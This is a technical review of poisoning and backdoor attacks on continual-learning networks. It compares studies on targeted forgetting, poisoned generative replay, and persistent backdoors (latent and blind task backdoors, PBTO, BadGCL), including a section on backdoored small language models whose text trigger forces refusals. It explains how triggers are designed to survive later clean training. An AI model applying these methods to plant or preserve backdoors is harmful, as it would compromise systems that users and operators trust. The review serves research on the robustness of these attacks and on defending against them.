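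A negative score means that final accuracy was higher than initial accuracy. For WA, it was higher by 4.36 points on average. The score is an average over tasks, so it doesn't show when a change took place. It therefore doesn't support Perla and colleagues' interpretation that a learner with a negative score resisted the attack in early tasks and became vulnerable later.

Transferability has a similar problem. In Cho and colleagues' tests, plain replay with 20 exemplars per class misclassified about 51% of ordinary CIFAR-100 test images. We can't tell whether 53% reflects a large effect or almost none without knowing how many of the altered images the learner would have misclassified anyway. The measure also treats the altered images as inputs to the classifier, so it is weak evidence of what happens when the learner trains on them.

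The three learners with the lowest forgetting scores in the table, iCaRL, FOSTER and WA, all use distillation, while the other three rely on stored labels. This would be expected if wrong labels did more harm than copied scores. But distillation can also reduce ordinary forgetting, which would produce the same pattern even if the attack had no effect.

The scores also depend little on the attacker's knowledge. Stand-ins trained on the learner's own dataset gave slightly lower forgetting for five of the six learners, although they should help the attacker. Perla and colleagues conclude that separate data reveal weaknesses better, but the scores may mostly reflect the learners themselves. Neither measure isolates how much the stored exemplars contributed.

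### Making a learner forget one task

Earlier attacks aimed to erase only one chosen task. In *Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks Against Continual Learning Neural Networks*, Li and Ditzler (2022) assume the attacker has the network's weights and the data for both the current task and the task to erase. The attacker can make small changes to some of the current task's images but can't change their labels or insert old images.

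Li and Ditzler's attack can make a network forget cats by training it on altered images of something else. The effect is similar to training on cats with wrong labels, which would be the simplest method. A training step depends on the images only through the gradient of the loss, so two sets of images with the same gradient change the weights in the same way. The attack alters the new images until their gradient points in nearly the same direction as the gradient of mislabelled images from the old task. Each altered image keeps its correct label, so checking the labels will not reveal the attack.

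Li and Ditzler report that accuracy on the chosen task fell significantly. They tested three weight-penalty learners in task-incremental and domain-incremental settings. These learners store no old examples, so the result isn't evidence that a memory carries poison. A clean memory might even protect against this attack, since replaying correctly labelled cats pushes the weights in roughly the opposite direction.

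*PACOL* (2023) describes a similar attack and tests it on generative replay as well as weight penalties. It also finds that even a few mislabelled images of an old task, inserted into later tasks, can cause serious forgetting, and that the damage is greater than in a network trained only once. *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning* (2022) also concerns learners without a memory. According to Sharshar and colleagues, its attack poisons particular tasks and exploits the assumptions that weight-penalty learners make about stability. Pawlak and colleagues also found that poisoning a single task can increase forgetting in learners that keep no exemplars. A learner can therefore forget more after an attack without having stored any poisoned examples.

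### When a generator replaces the memory

Generative replay falls between these cases because the learner stores no old images but trains on imitations of them. In *Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting*, Kang, Shi and Zhang (2023) exploit the differences between these imitations and the original images. They describe their attack as the first poisoning attack to promote catastrophic forgetting, although Li and Ditzler's appeared the year before.

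Their attacker can change only the current task's data and has no access to the learner's weights or its generated images. The attacker trains a stand-in classifier and generator and uses them to design a different faint trigger for each image. Some images get their own trigger and a wrong label. Others get a trigger made for a different image and keep their correct label, so that the classifier learns to react only to an image's own trigger.

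While the learner trains on this task, it connects the wrong labels with the triggers and still classifies clean images correctly. The generator then learns to reproduce the poisoned data, but the triggers vary in too complicated a way to reproduce easily, so it tends to lose them and keep the wrong labels. In the next task, the classifier trains on what look like ordinary images with wrong labels, and its accuracy on the old task drops.

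Kang and colleagues checked this explanation by training a detector to spot triggers in generated images. When the trigger was a white square in the corner, the generator reproduced it about as often as it occurred in the training data. With the varying triggers, only about 40% of generated images contained a trigger, even when 90% of the training images did.

On Split MNIST, the attacker gave wrong labels to 25% of each task's images and added mismatched triggers to another 15%. Accuracy on the current task stayed near 100%, but accuracy on earlier tasks fell to around 25%. Accuracy on earlier tasks had stayed high with clean data and the same kind of generator. On Split CIFAR-10, it fell to zero under attack, as it did for a learner with no replay.

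Less poison gave less consistent results. With 5% of images in each of the two groups, accuracy on earlier tasks stayed above 70% in one test. In another, which used a stand-in classifier with a different design from the learner's, accuracy fell from 90% to 35%. Knowing less about the learner shouldn't make the attack stronger, so the effect probably varies a lot between networks or runs.

These comparisons are good evidence that the replayed data caused the damage. The classifier handled clean images well while learning the poisoned task, and clean replay preserved that ability where poisoned replay did not. But the harm depends on the generator making bad copies of the poisoned data. Kang and colleagues point out that their attack would fail to cause forgetting if replay reproduced that data exactly, as an exemplar memory does. The classifier would train again on each trigger paired with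 its wrong label, so it would remain accurate on clean images and keep the backdoor.

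## Backdoors in learners that replay poisoned data

An exemplar memory replays a triggered image unchanged, with its wrong label. Replaying it in every task may therefore reinforce a backdoor that would otherwise fade during later training. But learners without an exemplar memory can also keep a backdoor, so a lasting backdoor doesn't necessarily depend on stored poisoned images.

### How replay renews a backdoor

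Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to some pictures of dogs and labels them "cat". As a simplification, assume the trigger changes an image's features from $\varphi(x)$ to $\varphi(x)+\delta$, where $\delta$ is the same for every image. The trigger then changes the cat score by $w_{\text{cat}}^\top\delta$. If the other scores stay the same, this number is the strength of the backdoor, and the network classifies a triggered image as a cat if the image's top score was ahead of its cat score by less than this number before the trigger was added.

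Later training on clean pictures of cows can weaken the backdoor. Under cross-entropy, training on one such picture $x'$ subtracts $\eta\,p_{\text{cat}}\,\varphi(x')$ from the output weights for "cat", where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $p_{\text{cat}}$ is the probability of "cat" for that picture. The backdoor's strength falls by $\eta\,p_{\text{cat}}\,\varphi(x')^\top\delta$, which is zero if the cow's features are orthogonal to $\delta$. Clean pictures don't contain the trigger, so they never directly train the network to label a triggered dog as "dog". They weaken the backdoor only if their features happen to overlap with $\delta$, or if training on them changes $\varphi$ until the trigger no longer produces the same $\delta$.

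Replaying a triggered dog with the label "cat" changes the strength by

$$\eta\,(1-p_{\text{cat}})\left(\varphi(x)^\top\delta+\|\delta\|^2\right),$$

where $p_{\text{cat}}$ is now the probability for the triggered dog. Unless the dog's own features point strongly against $\delta$, this is an increase. As with any stored wrong label, the increase is tiny while the network still gives the attacker's answer and grows once it stops doing so.

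A trigger $\delta$ can affect more images than an ordinary labelling error. Correctly labelled dogs counteract a single mislabelled dog because they share its features, but they don't weaken the link between $\delta$ and the wrong label because they don't contain $\delta$. Every triggered exemplar strengthens that link. The attacker can then add the trigger to any image, including images of classes introduced after the poisoning.

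A-GEM should renew a backdoor less than plain replay does, because it uses its memory only to block updates that would raise the loss on stored examples. A few triggered images also contribute little to the average gradient it uses to identify those updates.

### What the trigger has to do in iCaRL

iCaRL ignores the network's scores when it classifies, so a high cat score is no use to the attacker by itself. The trigger has to move an image's features closer to the cat prototype than to the prototype of the image's real class.

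A poisoned prototype can't create a backdoor alone. Suppose the feature extractor ignores the trigger, so that $\delta=0$. Triggered dogs stored as cat exemplars still pull the cat prototype towards the dogs, and a few borderline dogs may be classified as cats. But this happens with or without the trigger, so it is an ordinary loss of accuracy rather than a backdoor. At the other extreme, if the trigger gave any image the features of a typical cat, the backdoor would work even with clean cat exemplars.

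In between, triggered images may form a cluster of their own. Suppose clean cats have the features $(1,0,0)$, clean dogs have $(0,1,0)$, and triggered dogs have $(0,a,b)$ with $a^2+b^2=1$, so that $a$ measures how much they still resemble dogs. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the cat exemplars are triggered dogs, iCaRL classifies a triggered dog as a cat when

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+\varepsilon^2}}>a.$$

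The left side is the triggered dog's similarity to the cat prototype, and the right side is its similarity to the dog prototype. If one of the 20 exemplars is a triggered dog, the left side is about 0.05, so the trigger must remove nearly all resemblance to a dog. If seven are, the left side is 0.47, and the trigger needs to remove only a little more than half of that resemblance. A "5% poisoning rate" leaves roughly one triggered dog among the exemplars if the 5% refers to the class, and roughly seven if it refers to the whole task.

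iCaRL's training also renews a backdoor less forcefully than plain replay, because later tasks only try to preserve the cat score that the previous network gave a triggered dog. If that score slips from 0.9 to 0.7 during one task, the next task tries to hold it at 0.7, whereas plain replay would push it back up.

### Eleven learners and one checkerboard

In *Backdoor Attacks Against Incremental Learners*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues attacked eleven learners with the same trigger. Six use replay: plain replay, A-GEM, iCaRL, deep generative replay (DGR) with and without distillation, and Replay through Feedback, which also trains on generated images. Four limit how much the network changes: elastic weight consolidation (EWC), its online version, the similar weight penalty Synaptic Intelligence, and Learning without Forgetting. The eleventh, XdG, uses a different random subset of neurons for each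 task.

The main tests used permuted MNIST, which has ten tasks. Every task contains all ten digits, with the pixels rearranged in a fixed order that differs between tasks. Zhong and colleagues added the checkerboard trigger to 5% of the images (3,000) in either the first or the last task and left the other nine tasks clean. After training on the last task, they measured accuracy on clean and triggered images from all ten. They ran each test three times.

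The attacker gives all the poisoned images in a task the same label, but the goal is to cause any error. A triggered 7 counts as an error whether the learner classifies it as the attacker's label or as a 4. The results are therefore accuracies on triggered images, which can't be converted into attack success rates. The trigger could also lower accuracy just by making digits harder to read, so Zhong and colleagues also tested learners trained only on clean data on triggered images.

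In the domain-incremental and class-incremental scenarios, accuracy on triggered images from the poisoned task fell to nearly zero, and the damage spread to other tasks. For DGR, poisoning the first task brought accuracy on triggered images from all later tasks to nearly zero, while poisoning the last task lowered it by only about 30% on earlier tasks.

The task-incremental scenario should be harder for the attacker, because the learner knows which task each image comes from and can give every task its own output weights. The backdoor still spread in most of the five learners for which Zhong and colleagues show results. The exception was XdG, whose tasks share few neurons, which suggests that shared weights are one way a backdoor can reach other tasks.

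They then reduced the share of poisoned images in steps from 5% to 0.1%, in the domain-incremental and class-incremental scenarios. Above 1%, the attack worked consistently on most learners, and even at 0.1% it clearly lowered the accuracy of all of them. With 0.1% of the first task's images (60) poisoned, EWC's average accuracy on triggered images from all ten tasks was 14.48%, about 80% lower than without the attack.

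Poisoning several tasks lightly also worked. With 1% poison in tasks 2, 5 and 8, the damage to four domain-incremental learners was similar to or greater than the damage from 5% in a single task. Zhong and colleagues point out that this takes 80% fewer poisoned images per task, though the total falls by only 40%, from 3,000 to 1,800. The attack also worked when the trigger in each poisoned task had only two rows of the checkerboard and the full pattern appeared only at test time, so a learner can combine parts of a trigger from different tasks.

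### Why early poison spreads further

Zhong and colleagues attribute the effect of timing to competition between what the network has learned about digits and what it has learned about the trigger. Networks tend to learn the easiest clue available, and a fixed checkerboard is easier to learn than a handwritten digit. If the first task contains the trigger, the network comes to rely on it at once, and the methods that preserve old knowledge then preserve this reliance too. If only the last task contains the trigger, the network has already learned the earlier tasks from clean images. The same methods preserve that learning, so the network can still classify an image from an earlier task correctly when the trigger is added to it.

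The explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it directly. In a learner with generative replay, the generator can also reproduce triggered images from early poison throughout nine later tasks, while poison in the last task can't be replayed in a later one. Repeated replay and competition between clues would each make early poison more damaging, so the result doesn't favour either explanation.

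Permuted MNIST may also exaggerate the spread. The trigger is apparently added after the pixels are shuffled, so it looks the same in every task even though the digits look different. A network that has learned to respond to the checkerboard in the first task can respond to it in a second-task image without recognising anything else in the image.

The order of tasks matters less if training repeats in a cycle. Zhong and colleagues describe institutions that train a shared model in turn, each passing it to the next, and then start again with the first. Poison from the last institution in one round therefore comes before all the training in the next round.

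### Triggers on digits that nobody poisoned

The most direct evidence that replay can carry a trigger forward comes from DGR's generated images. Zhong and colleagues trained DGR on Split MNIST and poisoned only the first task, which contains 0s and 1s. They then examined the images the generator produced for replay during the third task. The checkerboard trigger appeared on 0s and 1s, as expected, but also on 2s and 3s, even though the second task contained no triggered images.

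The generator learns from new images and its predecessor's output together, so it evidently combined the checkerboard from one task with the digits from another. DGR's labeling could make the poisoning worse, because the previous classifier labels the generated images. If that classifier's backdoor works, it will give a generated 2 with a checkerboard the attacker's label, and the next classifier will train on a poisoned example that the attacker never supplied.

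An exemplar memory stores only images the learner received, so it can preserve triggered 0s but can't create triggered 2s. However, a generator may lose a more complicated trigger, as happened in the attack by Kang and colleagues.

The generated checkerboards show that poison was present during later training. Zhong and colleagues didn't compare this learner with one that replayed the same digits without the checkerboard, so their experiment doesn't establish how much of the backdoor depended on that poison.

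### Weaker effects on photographs

The attack still spread between tasks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but Zhong and colleagues describe its effect as weaker. For CIFAR-10, they used five tasks of two classes each in the class-incremental scenario and tested the four learners that performed relatively well in that scenario: iCaRL, plain replay, DGR and Brain-Inspired Replay, an improved form of generative replay. They again poisoned either the first or the last task. For CIFAR-100, they tested only Brain-Inspired Replay. They report all the results, including iCaRL's, in charts without exact figures.

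They suspect that the learners forget the backdoor along with old tasks. On MNIST, these methods retain old tasks very well, so they also retain the trigger. On CIFAR, they forget much of what they learned and may also forget the trigger. They therefore expect better learners to be more vulnerable.

Measuring damage as a drop in accuracy could also produce part of this pattern. A trigger can lower accuracy by up to 90 points if the learner gets 90% of old clean images right, but by at most 30 points if it gets only 30% right. The attack success rate would be more informative here because it measures how often triggered images still receive the attacker's label.

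Guo and colleagues did track the attacker's label, and they also saw ordinary backdoors fade. They planted three known backdoors in the first of five CIFAR-10 tasks and trained a ResNet-18 with DGR. For each attack, they mapped the network's attention on a picture of a dog. With a standard BadNets trigger, the attention had moved from the trigger to the dog's face by the third task, and the network classified the picture correctly again. This happened at the fourth task for a trigger that changes from image to image, and at the second for an attack that leaves the labels correct. The attacks' success rates also declined over the sequence of tasks.

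Generative replay therefore doesn't guarantee that a backdoor will last. The generator may have been too poor to reproduce the trigger, since the same network reached only 64% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 data with DGR, compared with 91% with A-GEM. Backdoors also fade in other kinds of learner. *BadGCL* (2026), on continual learning with graph data, lists "backdoor decay" among the reasons earlier attacks fail.

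### Earlier attacks on a task already learned

In three earlier studies by Muhammad Umer and Robi Polikar, the first with Glenn Dawson, the attacker instead waits until the network has learned the first task from clean data. The attacker then poisons later tasks so that the network misclassifies first-task images containing the trigger. The researchers call the result a "false memory".

Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020), in *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners*, attacked EWC in the task-incremental scenario. They used five tasks and put a trigger, a small grey square, on 1% of the images. On permuted MNIST, they poisoned the last four tasks, the last two, or only the last, then added the trigger to half of the test images from the first task. Accuracy on that task fell from about 98% without triggers to 68.6% with four poisoned tasks, 90.4% with two and 91.4%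 with one.

These averages include the untriggered half of the images. If both halves were equally difficult, the network classified about 39% of the triggered images correctly after four poisoned tasks and about 85% after one. The attack therefore falls far short of the "complete control" that Umer and colleagues claim, at least when only the last task contains poison.

They also state that the model won't forget the misinformation over time. Their experiments can't confirm this, because all three versions of the attack poison the last task, and no clean training follows to test whether the backdoor persists.

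In *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models*, Umer and Polikar (2021) extended the attack to other weight penalties and to DGR, replacing the square with a faint frame around the digit. They found that generative replay has a "built-in, natural defense" against an attacker who doesn't know about it. While the learner trains on poisoned later tasks, it also replays clean images of the first task, which helps it retain what those digits look like.

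Their attacker gets around this by taking images from the first task, adding the trigger and a wrong label, and mixing them into the later tasks. A year later, in *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger*, they mixed them into only the last task. The table gives DGR's percentage accuracy on the first task in the class-incremental scenario. The test images of 0 carry no trigger, and all the others do. Rotated MNIST turns the digits by a different angle in each task.

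| Data and learner | No attack | Poison in tasks 2 to 5 | Poison in task 5 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST, DGR | 73 | 9 | 8 |
| Rotated MNIST, DGR with distillation | 80 | 9 | 10 |
| Split MNIST, DGR | 84 | 42 | 43 |
| Split MNIST, DGR with distillation | 95 | 43 | 44 |

The attacker leaves images of 0s alone, and these make up about a tenth of the rotated digits and just under half of the Split MNIST images. The learner must therefore have misclassified nearly every triggered image, even when poisoned data made up 1% of a single task.

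This looks very different from the 30% drop that Zhong and colleagues measured after poisoning the last task. The most likely reason is that their attacker had only images from the last task, while Umer and Polikar assume an attacker with images from the task under attack. In the class-incremental tests, the poisoned images also carry a label that belongs to the first task, so a learner that accepted only the current task's labels would reject them.

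*False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger* reports attack success rates of 99% and 100% against the two versions of DGR on CIFAR-10 photographs. These results are for the domain-incremental scenario, because generative replay fails at class-incremental learning on CIFAR-10 even without an attack.

None of the three studies tests stored exemplars. In the last one, Umer and Polikar deliberately leave them out, partly because they argue that replaying original data breaks the basic assumption of incremental learning. Their results also show that replaying clean data can work against an attacker. A memory can therefore weaken or renew a backdoor, depending on what the memory contains.

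### Stored poison or general retention

EWC provides the best evidence that a backdoor can last without any exemplar memory. Zhong and colleagues used it to train a network on ten tasks, with 60 poisoned images in the first task and only clean data in the other nine. The backdoor still worked after the last task. EWC replays no old images, so the weights alone must have carried the backdoor. Three years earlier, Umer and colleagues had similarly explained that EWC protects what the network has learned, including what an attacker has taught it.

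Replay learners also preserve what they have learned. If the backdoor survives in plain replay too, replaying the stored triggered images may have reinforced it, or it may have survived in the weights as it did in EWC.

Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks*, argue that a contaminated memory may reinforce the trigger by repeatedly exposing the model to poison. They don't test this separately, but they report how several replay learners respond to a BadNets trigger on 5% of every task. Each learner had a memory of 500 images and used the same pretrained vision transformer. The table gives clean accuracy and attack success rate in per cent, from one run each. ER-ACE is plain replay with a modified loss.

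| Learner | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: success | CIFAR-100: accuracy | CIFAR-100: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Experience Replay | 93.79 | 13.07 | 31.31 | 45.08 |
| ER-ACE | 93.05 | 52.10 | 58.77 | 0.84 |
| GEM | 93.73 | 47.22 | 75.29 | 2.45 |
| A-GEM | 87.58 | 14.23 | 31.64 | 44.91 |

A backdoor's success depends on more than whether the learner has a memory. Memory size and poisoning rate are the same throughout, yet success ranges from under 1% to over 52%, and the ranking of the learners reverses between the two datasets. On CIFAR-100, the backdoor succeeded most often in the two learners with the lowest clean accuracy. Some of that success could be ordinary misclassification, if those learners tend to choose the attacker's class anyway.

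In a comparison more relevant to the memory, the same paper tests Lin and colleagues' own learner, which adds a small module for each task and stores no images, with its defences switched off. On CIFAR-100, the attack succeeded 27.5% of the time against this learner and 35.8% of the time against a version of Dark Experience Replay, averaged over three runs. The attack evidently didn't need stored images to be fairly successful. But the two learners differ in much more than memory, and every task in these experiments brings new poisoned data. The measured success rate would still be high if the backdoor faded after each task, because the next task would plant it again.

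A better experiment would start from a single poisoned network. After the first task, the researcher makes three copies and trains them on the same clean later tasks, with the same random choices. The researcher keeps the poisoned exemplars in the first copy's memory, deletes them from the second's, and replaces each one in the third's with a clean image of the class named on its label. All three copies begin with the same backdoor, so any later difference between them comes from the memory.

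The comparison between keeping and replacing the poisoned exemplars is the most informative because both memories are the same size. Removing exemplars without replacing them also leaves the class with less replay, which could speed up forgetting of every kind. Removal is still worth testing because someone who finds poison in a memory may have no clean images left to replace it.

Suppose that after the last task the trigger succeeds 80% of the time when the learner replays the poisoned exemplars and 50% when it replays clean replacements. Suppose also that a learner that never saw any poison gives the attacker's label to 5% of triggered images. The backdoor then accounts for 75 percentage points of the 80% success rate. The stored poison explains 30 of those 75 points, or 40%, and general retention explains the other 45. In a learner with distillation, general retention includes whatever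 each new network copies from the poisoned one while training on clean images.

iCaRL needs one further control, because replacing an exemplar changes the cat prototype as well as the training data. Classifying with the same clean prototypes for all three copies would isolate the effect of training. Classifying with each copy's own exemplars would then show what the poisoned prototype adds. For generative replay, the equivalent would be to filter triggered images out of the generator's output in one copy and leave them in the other.

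A brief search found no study that ran this comparison for a backdoor. The closest experiment is by Ariffin and colleagues. They changed only the labels in a memory, so they could attribute the damage to the memory, but they mislabelled every record and used no trigger.

The results so far suggest that the effect of poisoned exemplars depends on how well the learner retains a backdoor without them. On permuted MNIST, EWC kept a backdoor through nine clean tasks, so replaying stored poison would have added little. On CIFAR-10, ordinary backdoors faded within a few tasks, so replay could do much more to renew them. Poisoned exemplars could therefore matter most for plain replay and iCaRL on photographs. Zhong and colleagues tested both methods. Repeating their first-task attack with clean replacements for the poisoned exemplars in memory would show how much of the remaining damage comes from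 those exemplars.

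## Backdoors that survive later clean training

An ordinary backdoor tends to fade when no poisoned exemplars renew it. Guo and colleagues tested three such backdoors with Learning without Forgetting, and all three faded, at least on the picture of a dog used as an illustration.

The backdoors faded less completely than a single picture can suggest. Averaged over the five CIFAR-10 tasks, the three attacks still succeeded 73% to 75% of the time. A success rate that fell in equal steps from 100% would average 75% if it ended at about 50%. How much of the backdoor would remain at 50% depends on which images the test counts, because each task has only two classes. A network that ignored the trigger would score about 50% if half of the triggered images already belonged to the attacker's class, but only about 12%, the learner's ordinary error rate, if none did.

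### Tying the trigger to weights that hardly move

To find out which parts of a network later training leaves unchanged, Guo and colleagues trained a small network on Split MNIST with six continual-learning methods, ten times each, and measured how far its weights moved from one task to the next. The average change was 5.46 for the four methods they call regularisation-based (EWC, Synaptic Intelligence, Learning without Forgetting and XdG) and 9.21 for the two that use old data (A-GEM and DGR). This makes sense because a weight penalty directly discourages change, while replay lets the weights move as long as the network still classifies the old examples correctly.

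Some neurons also change much less than others during later tasks. In a ResNet-18 trained with A-GEM on CIFAR-10, the 200 neurons picked as important to the first task changed by an average of 0.05, compared with 0.36 for 200 neurons picked at random. In a network under attack, the corresponding figures were 0.30 and 0.90, a smaller ratio. Different tasks relied on largely separate neurons, with an overlap of at most 6.4% between any two tasks.

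If a trigger shifts an image's features by $\delta$, the backdoor lasts as long as later training preserves the weights that produce $\delta$ and the weights that turn it into the attacker's label. In the first of Guo and colleagues' two attacks, the latent task backdoor, the attacker controls the training of one task, and all later training is clean. Someone who publishes pretrained weights for others to build on has this kind of access. The attacker ties the trigger to the weights that matter most to the task they control. The attack estimates importance the same way EWC does, so it puts the backdoor in the weights EWC protects most.

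The other attack, the blind task backdoor, needs no access to the training data or the training process. The attacker slips altered code for computing the loss into software that the victim uses. During training, that code adds triggers to some of the images and is designed to keep each new task from undoing what the network learned before. Because the code runs in every task, later training is never clean, so only the latent attack tests whether a backdoor survives clean training.

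The best evidence for the idea behind the latent attack comes from 20 runs with A-GEM. The loss on triggered images stayed low through all five tasks when the attack used the important neurons, but with random neurons it rose sharply from the second task on and the backdoor failed. The learner and the data were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the choice of neurons.

### Six learners that know the task

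The table gives results in per cent for a ResNet-18 on the five CIFAR-10 tasks, with a fixed trigger on 5% of the first task's images.

| Learner | Old data used | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, latent attack | Success, latent attack | Success, blind attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synaptic Intelligence | None | 81 | 80 | 90 | 95 |
| EWC | None | 86 | 82 | 90 | 95 |
| XdG | None | 86 | 78 | 82 | 89 |
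| Learning without Forgetting | None | 88 | 83 | 90 | 95 |
| DGR | Generated images | 64 | 63 | 89 | 94 |
| A-GEM | Stored images | 91 | 88 | 93 | 92 |

The latent attack's lowest success rate across two network designs and three datasets was 82%, against XdG. With the ResNet-18, the attack succeeded 90.8% of the time on average against the four learners that use no old data and 89.4% against the other two, DGR and A-GEM. The overall change in the weights therefore seems to be a poor predictor of whether a backdoor lasts. However, the comparison isn't quite even, because Guo and colleagues spread the backdoor over more neurons when attacking DGR and A-GEM.

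Starting the attack at a later task made little difference. In tests with EWC and A-GEM on the two MNIST benchmarks, the attack's success rate stayed between 81% and 99% whichever task the attacker chose. A physical object can also serve as the trigger. With an orange ball placed in real photographs, the attack succeeded 86% of the time against Learning without Forgetting and 82% against DGR.

Averages over tasks can hide a slow decline. In a test on newsgroup posts, split into ten tasks, the trigger was the name of a baseball player. The attacker added it to posts about hockey so that the network would file them under baseball. Success averaged 93.4% but was down to 85% by the last task. (Some of that success may not need a backdoor, since a baseball player's name could push any classifier towards baseball.)

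A network can also forget its old classes but keep a backdoor that the attacker designed to last. On permuted MNIST, DGR with a ResNet-18 reached only 37% accuracy even without an attack, yet the latent backdoor succeeded 91% of the time.

These results all come from task-incremental tests, not class-incremental ones, and the difference affects accuracy. EWC scored 100% on Split MNIST in these tests, but van de Ven and colleagues measured about 21% when the learner had to choose among all ten digits. The tests also leave out iCaRL and plain replay. A-GEM is the only tested learner that stores images, and it uses them only to block harmful updates.

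Whether a backdoor survives later training can depend on whether the learning is task-incremental or class-incremental. In task-incremental learning, later tasks can leave the output weights for the attacker's label unchanged, and that label only has to outscore the other classes in the same task. In class-incremental learning, it has to outscore every class seen so far. A trigger that gives "cat" a score of 5 and "dog" a 4 succeeds when those are the only choices, but fails if the network's bias towards recent classes gives "cow" a 6, even if the trigger's effect on the cat score hasn't changed.

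### Choosing among all the classes

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Class-Incremental Learning via Structural Invariant Anchoring* (2026) makes a related objection. It reports that the neurons most important to a task do not stay stable in class-incremental learning. The most advanced earlier attack, evidently the latent one, relies on their stability.

According to the paper, a set of directions in the features of the network's early layers stays stable. This can be true even when individual neurons change. For example, if two neurons contribute 3 and 1 to a signal, and after more training they contribute 1 and 3, the total is still 4. This may also explain how early layers can carry a lasting signal even though Guo and colleagues found that, with five of their six methods, early layers changed more than later ones.

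The paper's own attack, PBTO, uses these stable directions. The attacker trains a stand-in model on a series of practice tasks and designs one trigger that produces the chosen label at every stage of that model's training. The attacker then plants the backdoor by placing a few altered examples in the victim's early training data. The paper reports that PBTO's success rate was still high at the end of training on every benchmark, while the success rates of earlier attacks fell substantially.

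It also describes PBTO as the first persistent and targeted backdoor attack in class-incremental learning. But in *Attack On Prompt*, Nguyen, Tran and Ho (2024) had already planted lasting backdoors in class-incremental learners that adapt a pretrained transformer.

Figures from *BadGCL* allow a direct comparison between the two scenarios, though on graph data. A graph links items, as citations link research papers, and the neural network classifies each item using its neighbours' features as well as its own. The trigger is a small cluster of artificial items attached to a real one. The table compares the paper's own attack with a version of the latent attack adapted to graphs. The attacker acts only in the first task. The figures are attack success rates, in per cent, after the final task (the 35th on CoraFull and the 20th on Reddit). PDGNNs and CaT-CGL are both replay learners.

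| Data and learner | Latent attack, task-incremental | Latent attack, class-incremental | BadGCL, task-incremental | BadGCL, class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoraFull, PDGNNs | 83.15 | 2.98 | 99.46 | 98.74 |
| CoraFull, CaT-CGL | 84.58 | 5.28 | 97.12 | 95.94 |
| Reddit, PDGNNs | 82.12 | 5.45 | 98.17 | 95.48 |
| Reddit, CaT-CGL | 83.67 | 6.19 | 99.86 | 99.86 |

The latent attack's success rate falls from more than 80% to almost zero, as the objection about unstable neurons would lead us to expect. But the learners' accuracy on clean data casts doubt on the comparison. In the class-incremental test on CoraFull, PDGNNs scored 78.12% without an attack, 39.26% after the latent attack, and between 14% and 19% after each of eight ordinary graph backdoors. Poisoning a small share of one task shouldn't make a replay learner forget most of the other 34. If something in the set-up of these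 attacks caused that forgetting, the learner would probably have lost any backdoor too. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that BadGCL lasts than that the other attacks can't last.

### When clean training protects the backdoor

BadGCL lasts because its designers choose a trigger that the network can learn through much the same weight changes as the clean task. Let $g_c$ be the gradient of the loss on clean data from the first task, and $g_b$ the gradient of the loss on triggered data with the attacker's label. By the same calculation as in A-GEM, a small training step along $-g_c$ changes the backdoor's loss by about

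$$-\eta\,g_b^\top g_c,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the two gradients point in similar directions, $g_b^\top g_c$ is positive, and training on clean data makes the backdoor stronger. Whatever the learner does to remember the first task then also helps it to remember the backdoor. For graphs, the attack also keeps the trigger's effect steady as information passes from one item to the next.

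BadGCL barely lowers clean accuracy. On CoraFull, PDGNNs scored 77.93% in the class-incremental scenario after the attack, 0.19 points less than without it. But the attacker has far more power than someone who only supplies data. BadGCL assumes the attacker knows the network and the learning method and can change anything about the training of the first task, including the loss function and the weights.

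Both class-incremental learners in these tests replay old data, so the results don't show how much of the backdoor's survival depends on replay. In the task-incremental tests, the attack also succeeded about 97% to 98% of the time against SSRM, which relies on regularisation.

Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, applied the same idea to three small language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. Their trigger, a short string of text at the end of a prompt, makes the model refuse to answer. After planting the backdoor, they trained the models on clean film reviews and then on programming and maths problems, with some reviews mixed in. By the end, a plain backdoor worked 0% to 10% of the time, while one designed to align the two gradients worked 99% to 100% of the time. Alignment may not fully explain the difference. The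 plain trigger's gradient also pointed slightly in the clean task's direction (a cosine similarity of 0.20, against 0.60 for the aligned trigger), but its success rate still fell from 100% to 70% in the first round of clean training.

Cui and colleagues also tested the effect of replay in one of these models. The aligned backdoor succeeded 67% of the time when the second round of training contained no film reviews, and 100% of the time when it replayed clean ones. A memory can therefore help a backdoor survive even if it contains no poisoned examples. In Umer and Polikar's attack, by contrast, clean replay worked against the attacker. The effect seems to depend on whether the trigger competes with the clean task or aligns with it. For an aligned trigger, replacing poisoned exemplars with clean ones might make little difference, since both would protect the backdoor.

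### Weight penalties and inherited poison

A simple model shows how a weight penalty can preserve a backdoor with no old data at all. Suppose poison in the first task has moved one weight by $b_0$ from the value that clean data would have given it. Each later task is clean and adds a loss of $\tfrac12 h b^2$, which pulls the displacement $b$ back towards zero. The penalty adds $\tfrac12\Omega(b-b_{t-1})^2$, which holds it near its previous value. The sum is smallest at

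$$b_t=\frac{\Omega}{\Omega+h}\,b_{t-1}.$$

If the penalty is nine times as strong as the pull of the new data, 90% of the displacement remains after each task, so about 39% remains after nine tasks. If the clean data have no effect on this weight, then $h=0$ and the displacement never shrinks.

Some learners also add each new task's $h$ to the importance of the weight. The fraction that survives $n$ tasks is then

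$$\frac{\Omega}{\Omega+h}\cdot\frac{\Omega+h}{\Omega+2h}\cdots\frac{\Omega+(n-1)h}{\Omega+nh}=\frac{\Omega}{\Omega+nh},$$

or 50% after nine tasks in the same example. Training on all the data at once, including the poison, would give exactly this result, because it minimises $\tfrac12\Omega(b-b_0)^2+\tfrac{n}{2}hb^2$. In this model, the penalty does its job perfectly and retains as much of the backdoor as a learner that had kept every image.

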